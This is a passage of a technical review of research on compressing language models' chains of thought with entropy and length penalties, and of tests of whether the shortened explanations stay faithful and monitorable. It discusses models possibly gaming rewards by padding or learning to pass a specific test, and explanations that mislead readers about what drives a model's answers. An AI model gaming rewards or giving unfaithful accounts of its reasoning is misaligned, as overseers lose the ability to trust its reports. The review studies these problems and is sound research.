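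Training for accuracy had already removed 462 of the 958 tokens, so the entropy bonus accounts for about half of the cut. The bonus also lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 1.1 points, and the improvement over the original model came from the accuracy reward. One likely reason accuracy training shortens answers is that training programs cut off responses at a maximum length, and an answer cut off before it finishes earns no reward. This works like a much looser version of ThinkPrune's limit. On AIME 2024, the accuracy reward removed few tokens, and the bonus accounts for most of the reduction.

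Lowering entropy can keep a model from improving. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how reinforcement learning for accuracy tends to reduce entropy by itself, until a model's answers to a problem are nearly identical and it stops discovering better ones. Researchers usually counter this with a bonus for high entropy, the confidence penalty described earlier, but the bonus is hard to tune. In the paper's experiments, a bonus weight of 0.005 made the model's word choices almost uniform over the whole vocabulary within 40 training steps, and its answers became meaningless.

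Bin and colleagues checked for a loss of variety by giving the original and trained models several attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. On AIME 2024, the two models never differed by more than one problem out of thirty. On GSM8K, the trained model trailed by at most about half a percentage point. The bonus doesn't seem to have removed many routes to a solution, at least after this amount of training.

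### Rewarding falling entropy

*ETR* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the decline in entropy over a chain of thought. It divides the chain into steps at blank lines and calculates the entropy $H_t$ of each step $t$. The fall in entropy from one step to the next is $\Delta_t = H_{t-1} - H_t$, which is negative when entropy rises.

The obvious reward is the sum of all the falls, but everything in the middle cancels. For four steps, the sum is

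$$(H_1 - H_2) + (H_2 - H_3) + (H_3 - H_4) = H_1 - H_4.$$

Mathematicians call this telescoping. A steady decline and a series of wild swings earn the same reward if they start and end at the same values. Xiong and colleagues therefore keep a running trend that remembers earlier falls, and add up the trend instead:

$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad R = \sum_{t=2}^{T} S_t,$$

where $S_1$ is zero, $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A fall now contributes to its own step and, with a weight that shrinks by a tenth each time, to all later ones. Early falls therefore count for more than late ones. The program adds this reward, multiplied by a small weight, only when the answer is correct. The chains in this table are invented.

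| Entropy at each step | Plain sum | Trend reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 2.0, 0.4, 1.8, 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 2.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

The first two rows show the intended effect, a higher reward for the steady decline. The third row adds one more step at the same low entropy, which resolves no uncertainty. The reward still goes up, because the earlier falls keep the trend positive. The formula discourages further steps only if the trend has turned negative, although Xiong and colleagues argue that it does so once the model is confident.

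The chains still became much shorter in their experiments. The averages below cover three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 8,500 → 2,800 | 58.1% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8,700 → 4,400 | 69.5% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,900 → 5,100 | 74.0% → 79.1% |

The method also worked on programming problems, although the training data contained only mathematics. Qwen3-4B solved 53.7% of them with 1,839 tokens, up from 41.5% with 3,397.

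The accuracy gains probably overstate the method's effect on reasoning. Xiong and colleagues scored one answer per problem, had the model always choose the most likely token, and stopped it at 16,384 tokens. Reasoning models often get stuck in loops under these conditions, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 and 24.2% on GPQA, where the score was about the level of guessing. When Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested the same model with random sampling, it scored 53.1% and 48.9%. Training that shortens chains would raise Xiong and colleagues' scores just by letting the model finish.

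There is no version trained for accuracy alone, but the closest comparison replaces the trend with the plain telescoping sum. Trained this way, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% accuracy, about halfway between the original and the full method. Its chains shortened only from 4,200 to 3,600 tokens on MATH-500 and from 11,300 to 10,000 on GPQA, compared with 1,500 and 2,500 under the trend reward. So the trend seems to account for most of the shortening, but about half of the accuracy gain needs some other explanation.

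The explanation that the user reads after the chain of thought also became shorter. Before training, when asked for the remainder when 54 is divided by 6, one model wrote a 408-token answer with numbered steps and three alternative ways to confirm the result. After training, it wrote 64 tokens, explaining that 6 × 9 = 54, so the remainder is 0.

### Penalizing uncertain tokens in the overlong tail

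Adaptive Entropy-Sparing, the method of Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, responds most directly to the complaint about uniform penalties. It leaves the reward alone and lowers the advantage of individual tokens. The shortest correct answer in the group sets a reference length, $n_{\min}$. A token in a longer correct answer pays extra only if it comes after that point and is among the 10% most uncertain tokens in its answer. Its advantage is then

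$$A_i - \beta\,\eta_i \log\frac{t}{n_{\min}},$$

where $t$ is the token's position, $\beta$ is 2, and $\eta_i$ runs from 0 for the least overlong answer in the group to 1 for the most overlong. Wrong answers keep their ordinary advantages.

If the correct answers are 200, 400 and 600 tokens long, the reference length is 200. The 400-token answer has an $\eta$ of 0 and receives no penalty. In the 600-token answer, the penalty for an uncertain token is 0 at position 150, 0.81 at position 300 and 1.83 at position 500. The penalty makes a "wait" at position 300 less probable and its possible replacements, such as "therefore", more probable. Predictable tokens have few realistic replacements, so penalizing them would change the direction of the chain less.

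The next table compares the method with two uniform ones on the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Hou and colleagues also used. The harder set consists of two AIME competitions, law school entrance questions and GPQA.

| Training | Mathematics: tokens | Accuracy | Harder set: tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,467 | 64.9% | 14,477 | 27.0% |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 3,123 | 62.9% | 8,501 | 26.9% |
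| ThinkPrune | 3,242 | 66.7% | 7,049 | 28.3% |
| Adaptive Entropy-Sparing | 3,048 | 68.7% | 6,894 | 29.9% |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the method cut the average output length on the mathematics benchmarks from 4,712 to 2,510 tokens and raised accuracy from 74.1% to 75.2%. Accuracy on MATH-500 alone fell by one point.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues cite the results for Arora and Zanette's penalty as evidence against uniform penalties. ThinkPrune's results count against this argument, because it doesn't distinguish useful tokens from others, yet it still beat the original model and came within two points of the new method. The compared models were also trained on different data, and the comparison again lacks a version trained for accuracy alone. Reinforcement learning alone improves this 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it could explain a two-point lead.

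In a more informative test of the method, the researchers penalized random tokens instead of the same number of the most uncertain ones. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% with 1,734 tokens under the random penalty, compared with 91.7% and 2,103 tokens under the full method. Choosing tokens by entropy appears to work better than choosing them at random. But the random penalty also shortened the chains more, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. A weaker random penalty that left the chains equally long would have been a fairer comparison.

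### Can a model lower its entropy by padding?

Predictable filler lowers mean entropy, so Cumulative Entropy Regulation should also reward it. In the earlier example of a concise explanation and its padded version, the padding would raise the reward for a correct answer from 1.30 to 1.38. The trend reward has the same weakness, as the third invented chain shows.

The models in these experiments didn't exploit it by writing longer answers. Xiong and colleagues trained one version to minimize mean entropy, and its chains were about as short as those from their own method, at 1,300 tokens on MATH-500. Another version received the trend reward even for wrong answers, which removed the main obstacle to exploiting it. Its accuracy dropped, but its chains shrank to about 700 tokens on MATH-500 and GPQA.

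Jiang, Zhang and colleagues provide a likely reason. On all three competition benchmarks, they found that longer correct answers had higher mean entropy than the shortest correct answer to the same problem, by 0.03 to 0.07. The extra text in real chains is mostly hesitation and second attempts, which are less predictable than the rest. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already writes now and then, so a reward for low mean entropy will at first favour the shorter answers. A similar effect probably helps the trend reward. Before training, entropy tended to rise or stay level over a chain, and when the trend is negative, every further step lowers the reward.

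The version that minimized mean entropy wrote fewer steps and far fewer words such as "wait", but each step was longer than with the trend reward. Its total length still fell, so the longer steps wouldn't be visible from a token count alone. They may be a sign of padding, but they could also contain useful detail, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

Repetitive loops would be the extreme case. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found few loops in the answers their models wrote during training, but their method wouldn't penalize them, because it penalizes only tokens the model is uncertain about. A model that looped more often at the start, or trained for longer, might learn that repetition increases its reward. Xiong and colleagues trained for only 207 steps.

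## Are the shortened explanations more faithful?

Most experiments on shorter reasoning report token counts and accuracy, which don't show whether the remaining text gives the model's actual reasons for its answer. Researchers can't read those reasons directly from a large neural network, so they change the input and check whether the explanation fits how the model responds.

### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

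Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested how faithfully 75 language models explain their answers. They asked each model a question, inserted a random adjective or adverb, and asked again. If the answer changed, the inserted word had influenced the model, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

In one question, a teacher in a museum tells her students to be quiet, and the model has to judge the claim that she is trying to have her class enjoy the trip. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered that the text neither supported nor contradicted the claim. When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model changed its answer to "contradiction", and its explanation mentioned the new word.

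In another question, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the claim is that the man is outdoors. The model gave a 99.8% probability that the text left this open. Changing "building" to "greyish building" led it to give a 93.8% probability that the claim was true. It gave the plausible explanation that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, but the man was sweeping the ground in the original question too, so this can't be what changed the answer.

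The simplest score is the percentage of influential insertions that the explanations mention. It favours long explanations, and a model can score 100% by copying the whole input into every explanation. A correlation score closes this loophole by also counting how often the explanations mention insertions that had no influence:

$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(T-F)}{\sqrt{(Tk+F)\,\big((1-T)k+1-F\big)}}.$$

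Here $T$ is the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, $F$ is the share of other insertions that they mention, and $k$ is the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others. The score depends on the difference between $T$ and $F$, so mentioning more words indiscriminately does not raise it.

However, this score tends to favour short explanations. Inserting a random adjective rarely changes a model's answer. On ComVE, where the task is to pick the more nonsensical of two sentences, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answer, so $k$ is about 0.014. The table compares two invented styles of explanation at this value and at $k = 1$, where half of the insertions are influential.

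| Style | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Score, k = 0.014 | Score, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 30% | 5% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Comprehensive | 80% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Out of 1,000 insertions on ComVE, about 14 would be influential. The concise style would mention 4 of these and 49 of the others, while the comprehensive style would mention 11 and 394. The comprehensive style scores lower even though it misses far fewer influential insertions, because false mentions lower the score heavily when influential insertions are rare.

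Siegel and his co-authors saw this bias when they tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which got higher correlation scores when asked for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones. Training a model with a length penalty could therefore raise its correlation score, and appear to make its explanations more faithful, only because influential words are rare in the test.

Their remedy is a measure called F-AUROC, which tests a model at several levels of detail. The researchers ask for very concise, concise, comprehensive and very comprehensive explanations, and use a fifth prompt that doesn't specify a length. Each prompt gives one value of $T$ and one of $F$, which they plot as a point. They draw the outermost curve through these points, from the corner where a model mentions nothing to the corner where it mentions everything, and measure the area under it. An area of 0.5 means the explanations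 carry no information about which words mattered, and an area of 1 means they identify the influential words perfectly. The calculation doesn't use $k$.

A model that could write in both styles from the table would have an F-AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.625 if it could write only concisely and 0.70 if it could write only comprehensively. Training that moves a model from long explanations to short ones therefore doesn't raise F-AUROC, and can lower it if the model loses the ability to give details on request. To raise it, training has to make the explanations mention more of the real causes without adding false ones. In the experiments, larger models in the same family did this. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, gave users control over length but didn't clearly improve the trade-off.

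Word insertion is a crude test, and some of its faults could affect short explanations more than long ones. It looks for the inserted word or another form of it, so a summary that uses a synonym counts as a miss, and an explanation that calls the word irrelevant counts as a mention. The test also changes one word at a time, so it can miss a cause when the text already contains another sufficient reason for the same answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that removing a comma or rerunning the same prompt can change a language model's answer. Siegel and colleagues avoided variation between runs by always taking the most likely token, but a changed answer still doesn't prove that the meaning of the inserted word mattered.

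### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. Another language model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer, then guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised simulatability gain is

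$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}},$$

where $a$ is the share of correct guesses. If the predictor is right about 70 patients out of 100 without explanations and 79 with them, the explanations have removed 9 of its 30 errors, and the gain is 30%. The gain is zero if the explanations don't help and negative if they mislead. Copying the question or restating the answer should earn nothing, because the predictor has already seen both.

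The similar patients are real records that differ from the original in at most two features, such as age or cholesterol, so they read more naturally than sentences with random insertions, and the two features can interact. Mayne and colleagues collected 7,000 question pairs from seven datasets on health, business and ethics.

All 18 models tested had a positive gain, between 11% and 37%. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle is short and easy to apply, but it gives the wrong prediction for the second case.

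These results bear on whether a model has any access to its own reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt it, because a model writes its explanation through the same process as its answer, without any record of how it reached that answer. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a higher gain in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The models seem to have some access to their own reasons, though most of the gain came from information another model could have supplied.

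Inconsistent answers limit the gain, however good the explanation is. If a model answers "yes" to the same question 60% of the time, the best possible guess is right only 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by asking a model each question repeatedly and scoring a hypothetical predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, the limit on the gain was 78% and the actual gain was 36%, so inconsistency explained only part of the shortfall.

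### Fifteen tests of shortened reasoning

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to three of the length penalties from the previous section: ThinkPrune's hard token limit, L1's exact target length and Kimi k1.5's group comparison. They trained three reasoning models with each penalty on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, then tested the nine trained models on the seven datasets that Mayne and colleagues had used. They tested each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made 15 settings in total.

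The table shows the normalised simulatability gain in each setting, with the consistency of the model's answers in brackets. Consistency is the percentage of ten sampled answers to a question that match the model's most common answer.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 (90.9) | 32.7 (89.1) | 38.4 (91.9) |
| Hard limit | 29.6 (91.3) | 29.0 (87.9) | 38.5 (91.5) |
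| Group comparison | 33.1 (90.9) | 23.0 (84.9) | 29.7 (88.8) |
| Target of 512 tokens | 30.6 (89.4) | 24.6 (88.0) | 21.5 (84.7) |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 26.4 (89.3) | 24.3 (87.1) | 21.3 (84.4) |
| Target of 3,000 tokens | 25.3 (87.8) | 26.4 (86.2) | 20.3 (83.2) |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. It fell most for Olmo3-7B with a target length, where the chains of thought became about 70% shorter and the gain roughly halved. The four exceptions were the hard limit, the group comparison and the 512-token target on Qwen3-8B, and the hard limit on Olmo3-7B.

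The group comparison shortened both Qwen models' chains but affected the gain differently. Qwen3-8B's chains became 65% shorter, at around 350 tokens, while the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. The 95% intervals of these two figures overlap, so it is less certain that the gain rose than that it didn't fall. Qwen3-4B's chains became 75% shorter, and the gain fell from 32.7% to 23.0%.

Changes in faithfulness tracked changes in consistency much more closely than changes in length. Across the 15 settings, the change in gain had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency and 0.46 with the change in length. The L1 rows of the table show this within individual trained models. Raising the target from 512 to 3,000 tokens made the answers less consistent in all three models and also lowered the gain in two of them. If lost words were the main problem, the longer target should have raised the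 gain.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also estimated how much of each loss came from inconsistency. Before training, Olmo3-7B achieved a gain of 38.4% out of a possible 73.0%. With the 3,000-token target, inconsistency lowered the maximum to 47.1%. If the model had achieved the same share of the maximum as before, its gain would have been about 25%, but it was 20.3%. Inconsistency therefore explains about three quarters of the loss, assuming the share would otherwise have stayed the same. It explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings where the gain fell, but only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B with targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens.

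Nine of the 15 settings come from three L1 models, so the correlations rest on less evidence than 15 independent settings would provide. None of the settings uses a model trained on the same problems without pressure on length, so the mathematics training itself could have caused some of the loss in consistency. The hard limit is the closest substitute for such a model, since it puts no pressure on answers that already fit within it. It preserved faithfulness in two of the three models, which suggests that mathematics training isn't the main cause of the loss.

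### When the stated reason stops deciding the answer

The clearest loss was on a dataset of diabetes predictions. Before training, Olmo3-7B based its answers almost entirely on blood glucose. It answered "yes" for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and "no" for 99% of the others, and its chain of thought gave glucose as the deciding factor. This explanation was simple and accurate, and the simulatability gain was 76.7%.

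After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, the model answered "yes" in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and the gain fell to 11.8%. The chains still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but the model's answers no longer reliably followed that reasoning.

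It is debatable whether this makes the explanation unfaithful. The chain may be right that glucose is the strongest influence on each individual answer. But a reader will take "glucose is the deciding factor" as a rule and expect the model to apply it to the next patient, so the chain still misleads them about the model's behaviour.

Training made the answers more consistent on some other datasets. On the task of predicting whether bank customers would respond to a marketing campaign, L1 training raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and raised the gain by about 20 points. The averages in the table above therefore hide large changes in both directions. Higher simulatability doesn't always mean a better explanation, since a model can become easier to predict just by giving more consistent answers.

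The chains also became less informative, mainly when the model gave the second person a different answer. In these cases, reading the original models' chains had already lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, so the overall gain must have come entirely from cases where the answer stayed the same. After training, the chains lowered accuracy on the different-answer cases by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

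In one example, two patients differ only in genetic risk, which is low for one and medium for the other. The original Olmo3-7B answered "no" for the low-risk patient and "yes" for the medium-risk patient. In its chain for the low-risk patient, the model considered genetic risk, set it aside and concluded that glucose was "the main determinant". All three predictors wrongly guessed "no" for the medium-risk patient when they read this chain, but correctly guessed "yes" without it. The model had named the most important factor but dismissed the one that changed its answer. A length penalty could make this more common, because a brief explanation has less room for secondary factors.

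Lewis-Lim and colleagues also checked whether the chains revealed outside influences on an answer, such as the user's own opinion. Even much shorter chains mostly still did, except under the heaviest compression. Among other studies of length penalties, one found no consistent effect, while another found that a penalty made such influences harder to detect in simple tasks.

Other side effects of shortening depend on the method and the model. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared several ways of shortening Qwen3-8B's reasoning. L1-Exact raised the model's accuracy on questions in 29 languages from 65.9% to 68.2%, while a method that removes individual tokens lowered it to 60.3%. They also tested whether models recognize when the accompanying text can't answer a question. With L1-Exact, Qwen3-8B did so slightly more often (79.0% of the time, up from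 75.8%), but the smaller DeepScaleR-1.5B did so much less often (34.6%, down from 51.0%). These tests measure answers, not explanations, but they are further evidence that length alone doesn't determine what a model loses.

### Training on the model's own most influential word

Length penalties don't reward faithfulness, so any improvement is accidental. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* trains for faithfulness directly, with explanations of a single word. The researchers first measured how much each word in a text mattered to the model:

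$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w}),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $x$ is the text and $x_{-w}$ is the text with a placeholder instead of word $w$. If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "I hate waking up early" and 0.40 when the placeholder replaces "hate", that word has an influence of 0.55. The researchers then trained the model to name its most influential word when asked for the most important one. Nobody had to write explanations, and the right response depended on the model's own behaviour instead of on what a person would find convincing.

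To test the trained models, the researchers removed the word that a model named in its explanation and checked whether the model's answer changed. The table shows how often the answer changed, before and after training, for two versions of Tulu 2, an older model. The training data did not include the evaluation texts.

| Task | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of social media posts | 12.0% → 30.0% | 14.0% → 25.5% |
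| Whether one sentence follows from another | 19.9% → 45.7% | 17.7% → 29.9% |
| News topics | 24.8% → 19.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |

Faithfulness scores rose in five of the six cases. Training the models on correct labels instead made them more accurate but rarely more faithful, so the improvement came from training on the explanations.

The scores are low partly because one word often can't explain the answer. On a sample of the social media posts, even the words the researchers had selected for training changed the answer only 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. With just two labels, the most influential word is also the most likely to change the answer, so these figures are close to the best any one-word explanation could do. The trained models came near this limit. In most of the remaining cases, the answer probably depended on several words, so even the right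 word would be an incomplete explanation.

When the models could name as many words as they liked, training raised the larger model's score on the posts from 23.4% to 43.5%. Removing more words makes an answer more likely to change, but the trained models also did better when the researchers compared explanations with the same number of words. Training on the posts helped less on other tasks, where the larger model improved by 7.2 percentage points on pairs of sentences and 4.4 on news topics.

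The training examples and the test both relied on removing words, so the models may have learned to pass this particular test. The models named different kinds of words in different tasks, which is some evidence that they weren't using a simple trick. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations helped people predict the models' answers.

The models also became less accurate on some tasks. The larger model's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 65.3% on pairs of sentences and from 81.5% to 59.7% on news topics, although the paper describes accuracy as maintained. A less certain model changes its answer more easily when a word is removed, which could raise its faithfulness score without improving its explanations. This effect can't easily explain the higher faithfulness score on the social media posts, where accuracy rose.

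### Faithful explanations without extra length

Longer explanations can be more faithful even when faithfulness doesn't require the extra length. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added suggestions to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second language model read the first model's chain of thought and predicted what the first model would have answered without the suggestion. Training raised the probability of chains that led to correct predictions and lowered that of misleading ones, using for the latter the unlikelihood loss that Welleck and colleagues had used to reduce repetition.

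Hase and Potts compared two sources of good examples. With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned from its own more successful attempts, and its average chain grew from 137 to 187 words. In the other version, the model rewrote its unfaithful chains to state what had influenced it, and the program kept the rewrites that led to correct predictions. The average chain stayed almost the same length, at 133 words. This version also scored 81% on kinds of suggestion that weren't in the training data, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning alone. The score combines how often the reader recognizes a real influence with how often it avoids reporting a false one.

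This suggests that a faithful chain can replace a less useful sentence with a relevant one. It also suggests that length penalties conflict with reinforcement learning for faithfulness. If longer attempts are more often faithful, a reward for faithfulness will lengthen the chains, and a length penalty will counteract that. Rewriting might avoid the conflict by giving the model short, faithful examples that it rarely produces on its own. Hase and Potts didn't combine either method with a length penalty.

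Their training was much less effective for ordinary related questions, such as one about a different mineral mixture. It improved the reader's predictions on these questions by only about two percentage points, and in some datasets the improvement came from more consistent answers instead of better chains. It also helped little with suggestions that argued against an answer, raising the score only from 53% to 57%.

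Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, report larger improvements with explanations that are short by design. In one experiment, a model learned to imitate coins that landed on heads with different probabilities, but when asked for a coin's probability, it often gave a number that didn't match the flips it produced. The researchers rewarded it for stating a probability that made its own flips likely. On coins left out of this training, agreement between the stated probabilities and the model's behaviour rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. In another experiment, the model described in two or three sentences which requests it would refuse. After training, another model that read these descriptions predicted the refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%.

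The method can also keep the explanation fixed and train the model's behaviour to match it. For a case like the diabetes model, whose explanation named glucose although its answers no longer followed it reliably, training could either correct the explanation to include that the answer varies or make the answers follow glucose again. Pres and colleagues tested both approaches on the refusal task, but not on medical predictions or with a length penalty.

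### Which penalties have no such test?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested three length penalties, but the published experiments for most of the other penalties don't check the explanation by changing the input. This is true of the entropy penalty in supervised fine-tuning, the rewards for low or falling entropy, the penalty on uncertain tokens in overlong answers, unlikelihood training, the diversity reward, and CAREF, despite the claim that CAREF improves faithfulness. Sparsity penalties on selected words are a partial exception, because testing the unselected words for evidence the rationale left out can expose a degenerate rationale.

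Deleting reasoning steps, as Li and colleagues do, tests what Siegel and colleagues call causal faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Explanatory faithfulness is whether the text describes what determined the answer. A chain can have one without the other. For example, every step in a calculation may be necessary for the answer, while the chain never mentions that a hint in the question led the model to choose that method.

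An entropy penalty could raise a model's score on a simulatability test without improving its explanations. Suppose a model answers "yes" for one patient 60% of the time, and the penalty raises this to 95%. Someone who guesses "yes" is now right 95% of the time, even if the explanation hasn't changed. A fair test would therefore report how consistent the model's answers are alongside the simulatability gain, and compare the model with one trained on the same examples without the penalty.
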